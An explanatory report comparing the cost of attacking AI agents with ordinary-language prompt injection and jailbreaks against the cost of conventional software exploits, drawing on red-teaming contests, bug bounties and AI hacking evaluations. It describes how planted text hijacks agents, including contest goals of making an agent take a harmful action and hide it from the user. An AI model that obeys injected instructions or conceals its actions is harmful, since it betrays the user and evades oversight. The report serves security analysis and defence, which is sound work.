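# What it costs to attack AI systems with ordinary language, and what it costs to defend them

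## What is being compared, and how can its cost be measured?

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Companies first offered these models to the public as chatbots. Since 2023 they have also connected the models to email accounts, web browsers and company databases, so that the models can act as well as answer. This has opened a way of attacking computer systems with prose attacks, which are attacks on AI systems that consist of ordinary language and need no program code. The older kind of attack, the software exploit, is code or input that uses a flaw in a conventional program to make it do what its owner forbids. Finding an exploit usually takes specialist skill. The difference in cost between the two matters because the price of an attack affects who will attempt it and how often.

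### Why text can steer an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The language model at its centre takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. An ordinary program around the model assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then whatever the agent has fetched. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again. When an agent summarises the morning's email, the sequence therefore contains text written by everyone who sent an email, alongside the developer's and user's instructions.

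Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name, and a carelessly written website passes them on as commands. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database does not run the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate channel for data and only predict the next token. Developers can label the parts of the input and train the model to follow the labels, but the labels are also text. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), when a label and a style of writing point to different speakers, the style mostly determines the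 model's internal representation of who is speaking. David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved, and advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains whatever precautions they take.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied the attack on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They tested goal hijacking, which replaces the task the developer set, and prompt leaking, which exposes the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs achieved both, and they concluded that even "low-aptitude" attackers could do the same.

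In that work the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker can be someone else. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email, without accessing the victim's system directly. The paper demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications that ran on GPT-4. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV, and the recruiter's screening software treats it as an instruction.

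A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. It is universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct, although a single operation can use both. The distinction affects cost. A jailbreaker is the user, so they see every answer and can revise the prompt at once. Someone who injects a prompt by planting text in a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, and may have to rehearse on a copy of the target. Some jailbreaks also rely on strings of nonsense characters computed by an optimisation program. These take machine-learning skill and are not prose attacks.

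### Two comparisons

The claim that AI systems are cheap to attack can mean that a prose attack costs the attacker less than a software exploit would, or that it costs the attacker less than preventing it costs the defender. A lasting difference between the attacker's and defender's costs is a cost asymmetry.

Neither claim implies the other. Trying the factory-set password on a stranger's router takes no skill, but the owner can block this attack in a minute by changing the password, so attack and defence both take little effort. Stuxnet, the program with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was expensive to make but did not give them an advantage. Rebecca Slayton, in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017), judged that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian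 programme by less than three months.

Greshake and colleagues were comparing prompt injection with earlier attacks on machine-learning models, many of which involve heavy computation, when they wrote that it needs less technical skill and money. Their remark is not evidence that it also needs less skill or money than a software exploit, such as one used to break into a bank's web server.

### The attacker's cost per success

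Let F be the one-off cost of finding an attack, n the number of times the attacker uses it, c the cost of each use and p the chance that a use succeeds. The attacker spends F + n c in all and can expect n p successes, so each success costs on average

(F + n c) / (n p) = F / (n p) + c / p.

Suppose an attacker spends twenty hours, at $50 an hour, finding a working text, so F is $1,000. Each use costs one cent and succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 uses, the attacker can expect one success, at a total cost of about $1,001. With 100,000 uses, the cost falls to $2 per success. More uses can bring it closer to c / p, which is $1 here, but never below it.

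Reuse is therefore worth a great deal to an attacker, and it depends on how long an attack keeps working and on how many systems. Software exploits spread their fixed cost in the same way until the maker issues a patch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evidence that prose attacks can spread theirs across products. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, some attacks that participants had developed against one model also worked on others, particularly when the original target was the more robust of the two. (Red-teaming means authorised attacks on a system, made to find its weaknesses.)

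Different defences change different terms of the formula. A limit on the number of requests raises c, a patch reduces n and forces the attacker to pay F again, and a filter lowers p. Because the whole expression is divided by p, a filter that cuts the success rate from 50% to 1% makes each success fifty times as expensive. That increase is decisive if a success used to cost $10,000, but it hardly matters if the cost only rises from two cents to a dollar.

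### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it means little without the number of tries allowed. If each attempt independently succeeds with chance p, then all of k attempts fail with chance (1 - p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

If p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. A defence that stops 99% of attacks may therefore be enough against a single attempt but weak against an attacker who can keep trying.

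Published comparisons sometimes set an attack given many tries against one given a single try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. For the 89% figure, a forbidden request counted as answered if at least one of 392 responses complied, while the 31% figure was based on one response per request. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Errors by the judge that decides what counts as a success can also distort a comparison. The paper works through a case in which two systems each fail half the time, and a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each system reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

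The formula also assumes that p is the same for every target, but in practice it varies widely. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a hundred million cases. The average combined tasks on which the attack nearly always worked with others on which it rarely did, and repetition helps little when the chance of success is close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, in general, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, but much more slowly when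 averaged over many problems. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on one target and never on another. The average success rate is 1% on one attempt, but after 100 attempts on each target it is 43%, compared with 63% if both targets had a 1% chance per attempt.

Attempts may also not be independent because the defender is watching. David C notes that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, and that the failed tool calls along the way can give the defender an early warning.

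### The defender's cost

The cost of defense includes building a safeguard and running it, for instance when a second model checks each input. It also includes false alarms that someone has to review or that block legitimate work, and lost usefulness when a safer agent does less.

Most of these costs grow with total traffic, whereas the attacker's costs grow only with the number of attacks. If an agent reads a million messages a day and 100 are attacks, a filter that catches every attack but wrongly stops 0.1% of honest messages will stop about 1,000 honest messages, or ten for each attack. But the same filter protects every user from many attackers at once, so comparing its total cost with the cost of one attack is misleading. The fair comparison is between the attacker's cost per success and the defender's cost per success prevented. Calculating the defender's figure requires estimating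 how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded, which defenders seldom know.

Lost usefulness is the easiest of these costs to overlook. In *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating a product review containing a sentence that looked like an instruction. A model could obey the sentence, translate it like the rest or silently drop it. In ordinary security tests, a dropped sentence counts as a success, although the customer receives an incomplete translation. Across 48 combinations of model and defence, higher security usually came with more dropped content. One defence reached 97% to 98% security while preserving only 43% to 46% of the content the task needed. Further training can reduce this loss. In one defended model, it raised the share of content preserved in editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2% and kept security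 above 99%.

### How the balance shifts with investment

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine arguments for the attacker's advantage and nine for the defender's. The first group includes the familiar argument that attackers must win in the long run, because a defender has to cover every opening and an attacker needs only one. The second includes the argument that an attacker must get past every layer of defence. Both can hold at once. If an attack has to pass three independent layers and each lets through one in ten, then p is 0.1%, and 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Each added layer lowers p, but an attacker can offset that by trying more often. Layers matter a good deal against prose attacks, because an attacker who has planted an instruction still has further steps to complete. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier,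 Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides a full attack into seven steps, from injection to the final theft or damage, and urges defenders to assume that injection will succeed and to stop the attack at a later step.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more. They define the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. One of their measures is the ratio of the defender's investment to the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen degree of success. They showed that this ratio can change with the level of spending, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat such ratios as constant.

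Their model of software attacks concerns zero-days, flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds and repairs D. The attacker can then expect to be left with

A × (N - D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. With ten flaws and equal effort, two finds each leave the attacker 1.6 on average, five leave 2.5, eight leave 1.6 again and ten leave none. Rising investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows.

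Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully covering an opening must close it. Second, the defender must be able to cover every opening at some level of spending. Third, the attacker must be likely to find a gap below that level. Fourth, the attack must succeed if any opening gives way and fail otherwise. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a wall around a ship, so more missiles on both sides would favour the attacker. Of the attacks they mention, those that deceive people, such as phishing, are the most similar to prose attacks, but Garfinkel and Dafoe left these for later work.

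Prose attacks put two of the conditions in doubt. A repaired software flaw is gone, but a known attack may still occasionally succeed against a model trained to resist it, because the model's output varies from one run to the next. Complete coverage also looks unlikely if, as David C writes, there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. But many wordings may exploit the same weakness. CAISI suggests that some attacks carry over between models because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. If millions of wordings depend on a few weaknesses, repairing those weaknesses stops them all, and the zero-day model becomes a fair guide again. Otherwise, prose attacks look more like the missile case. A developer can also avoid the problem by removing the agent's access to anything valuable while it reads text from strangers.

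### What competitions, bounties and expert hours record

Public evidence rarely supplies F, n, c and p together. Competitions come closest to measuring p against an adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and changes the attack in response. Fixed tests can greatly underestimate p. When CAISI and British colleagues wrote new attacks for a model released in October 2024, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. But a competition's overall success rate includes failed exploratory attempts, so it understates how often finished attacks work. Organisers may count attempts (over 250,000 by more than 400 people in the contest that CAISI analysed) without recording the hours spent on them. Entrants also run no risk of arrest, and they may win by completing only the first of Schneier and colleagues' seven steps.

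A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws, so it puts a price on a flaw. A paid bounty shows that someone was willing to report a flaw for that amount. But the amount also depends on the company's budget and how much it fears the flaw, and it leaves out the unpaid hours of everyone who searched and found nothing. If nobody claims a bounty, the flaw may be hard to find, or the reward may be too small to attract a search.

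Expert hours are the most direct measure of F. Slayton found that skilled labour, rather than technology, made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both attacker and defender, so hours multiplied by a wage should capture much of what a difficult attack costs. This measure can understate the cost because it omits the years the expert spent learning the trade, and because published figures usually describe projects that worked. For prose attacks, an expert's hourly rate can also overstate the cost if an amateur would have found the same text in the same time.

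## What does it cost to attack ordinary software?

A software attack can cost from a few dollars to several million, depending on the target and how much of the work someone else has already done. The figures that make software exploits look expensive are prices at the top of that range, for new ways into up-to-date phones and browsers. Costs have fallen across much of the range in 2026 because AI models can now do a good deal of the skilled work.

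### The stages of an attack

An attacker who wants a new exploit first has to find a flaw, either by reading a program's code or by running the program on huge numbers of odd inputs and studying the crashes. This work has required people who know how software manages memory and checks permissions, and who can tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that exploiting a flaw is a separate job from finding it. Many flaws merely crash a program. A strong exploit makes the program run the attacker's commands, and has to do so on machines the attacker has never seen. Modern operating systems make this harder by placing data at unpredictable addresses. A failed attempt may also crash the target and alert its owner, so an exploit that works nine times in ten is worth much more than one that works half the time.

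An attacker can seldom take control of a modern device with only one flaw. Browsers open web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off area with few permissions, so an attacker who controls the page still needs a second flaw to escape it and perhaps a third to control the operating system. Attackers also break into company networks in stages, using access to one machine to get a password for the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack of this kind and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. If each step worked 95% of the time and any failure ended the attack, only 19% of attempts would succeed, so much of an expert's value comes from being able to recover when a step fails.

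The attacker also has to deliver the exploit, for instance through an internet-facing server or a link in a message. Delivery takes planning and some knowledge of how defenders monitor their networks. It often takes a persuasive email too, so software attacks have long used ordinary language, though to persuade a person rather than an AI system.

Few attackers have done all of this themselves. In the past, unskilled attackers could not exploit even a publicly known flaw without code from a more skilled programmer, according to Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Running that code took little skill. In the cost formula, one specialist bears the fixed cost F, which is then spread over many other people's attacks.

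### How long a new exploit takes

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, provides the best historical figures. It uses records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After someone had found a usable flaw, the median time to develop a fully working exploit was 22 days. At an assumed $100 an hour and eight hours a day, that is $17,600 of labour. This figure excludes the time spent finding the flaw and the searches that found nothing. The records also date from a time when many protections were weaker.

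RAND estimated that the flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, other people found and published only about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. An owner could therefore expect to use an exploit for years. But each use gave a victim the chance to notice it, which is a reason to save an expensive exploit for valuable targets.

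Such a low rate of rediscovery suggests that these programs were still at the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where more spending by both sides helps the attacker.

### What buyers pay

Ablon and Bogart report that the buyer often sets the price of an exploit, regardless of how long the flaw took to find. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for a chain of flaws that could do what commercial spyware does, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Google raised its top reward for a single flaw in its Chrome browser to $250,000 in August 2024.

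Brokers, who buy exploits and sell them mainly to governments, offer more. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense published a price list offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Such a list is also an advertisement, and it shows only what the broker says it will pay the finder. The final customer may pay much more. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the 2016 list prices of another broker, Zerodium.

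Brokers can outbid makers because their customers want to use the flaw. A government may have no other way to buy several years of access to a suspect's phone, and it wants the seller to keep the flaw secret. The maker wants to repair the flaw, and the exploit stops working soon after that. Makers also have less need to match a broker's price, since many researchers prefer a legal sale they can discuss publicly, and some would refuse to supply a spy agency at any price. The difference between the two offers therefore reflects the value of secrecy and the seller's scruples as well as the difficulty of the work.

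Prices for flaws in less protected products are much lower. Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into current products and the makers then receive the details. In Ireland in October 2025, entrants earned $1,024,750 for 73 previously unknown flaws in products including printers, storage devices and smart-home equipment. That is about $14,000 each, and Apple's top reward is roughly 140 times as much. The organisers also offered $1 million for a break-in through WhatsApp that needed no action by the victim, but nobody won it. The highest prices are for attacks that few people can carry out and that would do the most damage, so they are a poor guide to the cost of attacking products such as printers.

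### Cheap attacks on ordinary software

Many attackers exploit a flaw that the maker has already fixed but the victim has not patched, or log in with a stolen password. Others rent a ready-made kit. In each case F is close to zero for the attacker because someone else has paid it. The chance p that any one target is vulnerable may be low, but the attacker can try thousands.

Some attacks need little more than a mistake by the owner. The security company Intruder took control of five US Treasury web addresses for $3 each because of an oversight in how they were set up, as described in its *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each*. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, advanced AI models from four large developers reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

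A fair comparison with a prose attack therefore holds the target and the damage fixed. A $5 million iPhone exploit may give an attacker access to everything on any up-to-date iPhone. A sentence that makes one company's email agent forward a message does far less, so the natural comparison is with the cost of reading the same mailbox through a stolen password or a phishing email. The prose attack may be no cheaper than those methods. A price advantage is more plausible when the company has protected its passwords and installed its updates, so that a conventional attacker would need a new exploit, but has also given an agent access to the same data.

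### Finding flaws with AI

The cost of searching for flaws has fallen quickly. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, asked seven publicly available models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Finding it cost $43 in July 2026 and $4.24 in September, when the search took 13 minutes. Xint has an interest in showing that hacking is getting cheaper, and this is a single flaw that the company already knew was there. Someone searching V8 without that knowledge would also pay for the searches that found nothing.

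In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models of this class had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

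Epoch AI was nevertheless unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms after other AI tools had checked the code.

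Reviewers spend time on false alarms. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products. The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems. If three reports in ten are false, a reviewer has to check about 1.4 reports for each real flaw. Paying experts to check them can easily cost more than the $4 search. Attackers can avoid some of this checking by developing a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI found the clearest progress in exploit development.

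### Turning flaws into exploits

To measure that progress, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an exploit that let them run any command, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw. Turning a flaw into an exploit took a median of 22 days in the RAND study.

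People without training have benefited too. Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, had earlier given volunteers eight hours to attempt a set of practice break-ins with the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and people with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, which lets Claude models write and run programs, using models publicly available by April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process stalled. At least against targets this easy, a software exploit no longer takes much more skill than a prose attack, because the attacker can get it by describing a goal in ordinary language.

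Those targets were easier to attack because nobody was defending them. Models still struggle with harder ones. The testing company Irregular set models to work on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The targets that command millions of dollars may therefore be the last to become cheap to attack.

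### A whole network for $168

Progress in chaining has been even faster. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network in that attack was small and weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder one. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find.

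GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three OpenAI models in the test, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did the same in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

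The attack succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower. If the rate were 78%, twelve successes in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. Each run costs $168, so even at that rate a success would cost only about $215.

The test conditions matter more than this uncertainty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after a first break-in. The $168 therefore covers moving from a foothold to control of the network, but not gaining the foothold or hiding from defenders. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems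 or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search through.

Thesis9 also corrects some coverage that made the result look stranger than it was by comparing the model's five hours with AISI's five months of work on the network. AISI spent those months designing and building the network. No human team has published a time for breaking into it, so nobody can yet say how much cheaper the model is than a person on this task.

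### Who can get these prices

OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested, to approved security users and monitors its use. Other attackers would need to jailbreak the public version, so their cost of a software exploit includes the cost of the jailbreak. A developer that makes its models harder to jailbreak also makes software exploits more expensive for them.

Attackers can avoid these limits by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off access. In July 2026 AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. AISI has also measured the length of cyber tasks, in hours of expert work, that models can complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability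 is speeding past earlier projections*, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that open models can handle tasks about 35% to 55% as long as the best closed models can. AISI warned that the July figures do not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

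Attackers are already using open models in real attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, relays an analysis by the security company GreyNoise of a campaign that began at the end of August 2026. One operator directed a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at print-management software with two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents first broke in less than four hours after they started. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents had to write the exploits, but the flaws were already known, so the operator did not pay to find them.

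In early November, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, with more than a thousand repairs to the Linux kernel in a single month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said that cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access had helped reduce attackers' costs, but that none of the weaknesses was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems to have mostly made cheap attacks cheaper and faster, but the tests suggest that new exploits for moderately protected targets will follow.

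If software exploits become cheaper, the cost gap between them and prose attacks can narrow without AI systems becoming any more secure. Suppose a prose attack on a company costs $50 per success and a software attack that does the same damage costs $20,000, a ratio of 400 to one. If AI reduces the cost of the software attack to $200, the ratio falls to four to one, although the company's agent is as easy to manipulate as before.

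## What skill and effort does a prose attack take?

In two large public contests, people trying to manipulate AI agents succeeded about once in 30 attempts, and the organisers paid less than $5 in prize money per success. The first success against a particular target usually took far more work than average, and a small group of persistent entrants produced most of the successes. Once someone had found a working attack, reusing it took little effort.

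### Three public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, worked with AISI to run the largest contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which entrants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records private. Entrants either chatted with the agent directly or used indirect prompt injections. Entrants did not know which model they faced. An AI judge assessed each claimed success, and AISI staff reviewed appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these succeeded.

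Gray Swan also ran the contest that CAISI analysed, which was smaller and stricter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes, attacking 13 models with indirect prompt injections only. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Entrants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

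Microsoft and its research partners ran the LLMail-Inject contest in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants sent emails to a simulated assistant that summarised a user's messages and answered questions about them. To succeed, an attack had to get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Entrants knew how the defences worked and could see which steps had succeeded, but not the assistant's reply. The contest drew 461,640 submissions from 839 people, containing 208,095 unique prompts.

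Only about 3,000 of the 370,724 submissions in the first round completed every step. About 4% of the submissions that the detectors missed made the assistant use its email tool, compared with about 19% of those they caught. The texts that worked best on the assistant were also easier to detect, so entrants had to find one that both influenced the assistant and avoided detection.

The totals for the 2025 agent challenge in this table are sums of the figures for each model that Gray Swan (2025) published.

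| Contest | People | Models | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent challenge | almost 2,000 | 22 | 1,797,957 | 62,137 | 29 |
| Indirect injection contest | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 |
| LLMail-Inject, first round | 621 | 2 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | about 120 |

### Two success rates for one contest

Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 12.7% for the 2025 agent challenge, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. But only 62,137 of 1,797,957 attempts succeeded, or 3.5%, and no model on Gray Swan's list has a rate above 6.5%.

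The two rates most likely differ because they have different denominators. Gray Swan divided successes by chats, whereas Zou and colleagues divided them by "user sessions", a term they did not define. If a session could contain several chats, a rate of 12.7% would imply about 490,000 sessions with an average of 3.7 chats each. The indirect injection contest had a similar gap because entrants could test an attack before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of its chats but 12.8% of its 67,634 submissions. Zou and colleagues may instead have averaged the success rates of the scenarios, which would give an easy scenario with few attempts as much weight as a hard one with many.

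The 3.5% rate is the better guide to effort because every chat takes time. The higher rates are still useful for comparing direct and indirect attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories that included both kinds. When the goal was a forbidden action, they succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for direct attacks. Some of this gap may exist because the indirect attacks had easier targets, since Gray Swan assigned different target behaviours to each kind. Entrants could also see how the agent responded to the text they had planted, which real attackers often can't do.

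### Attempts, prizes and labour

On average, a successful attack in the indirect injection contest took 31 attempts and $4.63 of prize money. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts (one in 200) against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (one in 12) against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

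Prize money does not measure how much work an attack takes, because the organisers set the size of the fund. A fund of $40,000 would have cost the same whether entrants found 800 successes or 80,000. The 2025 agent challenge took almost as many attempts per success but paid only $2.76 per success, because its prize fund of $171,800 was smaller relative to the number of attempts. Only 161 of its entrants won anything.

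Entrants had other reasons to take part. The top ten in 2025 got fast-tracked job interviews, and in June Gray Swan (2025) announced that it had hired more than ten entrants as contractors. Prize sums also depend on what sponsors will pay. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

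The organisers did not report hours, so the labour can only be estimated roughly. If writing an attack, sending it and reading the response takes one minute, the indirect injection contest took about 4,500 hours, and the prizes paid less than $9 an hour. At a more realistic wage of $50 an hour, the labour for a successful attack would cost about $26 on average, $167 against Opus 4.5 and $10 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt took five minutes, these costs would be five times as high.

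### Advantages and handicaps

Entrants in the indirect injection contest had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and they faced no filters because the organisers had asked the models' vendors to switch them off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the success rates as upper bounds on how vulnerable an agent is when responding to a single request. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to manipulate. In later tests, attacks from the contest worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

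But entrants also had to hide the attack from the user, which made success harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria, mainly concealment, in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply met them in only 24% of such cases, so its overall attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who wanted to steal a file and did not care whether the user found out would therefore need about 50 attempts against Opus 4.5 instead of 200. The contest also excluded attacks that build up over several turns, which could succeed more often than the contest's rates.

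### The cost of the first success

The average of 31 attempts includes many successes from reused attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario but counted slight variations separately. Successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants had found an effective attack and were reusing it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of red-team successes may just be the same attack repeated.

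One way to correct for repetition is to count each combination of model and scenario once. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per combination, about seven on average, for a total of 2,679. That implies that entrants beat roughly 380 combinations, with about 700 attempts and $105 in prizes for each. A first success probably took fewer attempts, because the 700 include those made after a combination had already been beaten. The $105 is far below the $14,000 or so per flaw at Pwn2Own, but those flaws were in real products, whereas Gray Swan's agents were simulations.

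In LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues measured effort more directly by counting how many submissions each team that eventually succeeded in a given setting made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier, which is trained to recognise attacks by their wording, 159 against a detector that monitors a model's internal activity, and 506 against a second language model acting as a judge. At one minute per submission and $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $75 to $420. This is far less than the $17,600 for the median exploit in the RAND study, but those exploits worked on real software and date from before AI could help write them.

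The number of submissions varied greatly between teams. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, but against the text classifier the mean was 89 and the standard deviation was 426. Most successful teams therefore probably needed far fewer than 89 submissions, while a few needed many hundreds. Some teams also used attacks they had already developed in another setting, so their counts leave out part of the work.

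These averages exclude teams that never succeeded. In one task, teams had to make the assistant, running on GPT-4o-mini, leak a financial figure from someone else's email. Of the teams that attempted it, 60% eventually succeeded against the text classifier, but only 17% against all the defences combined.

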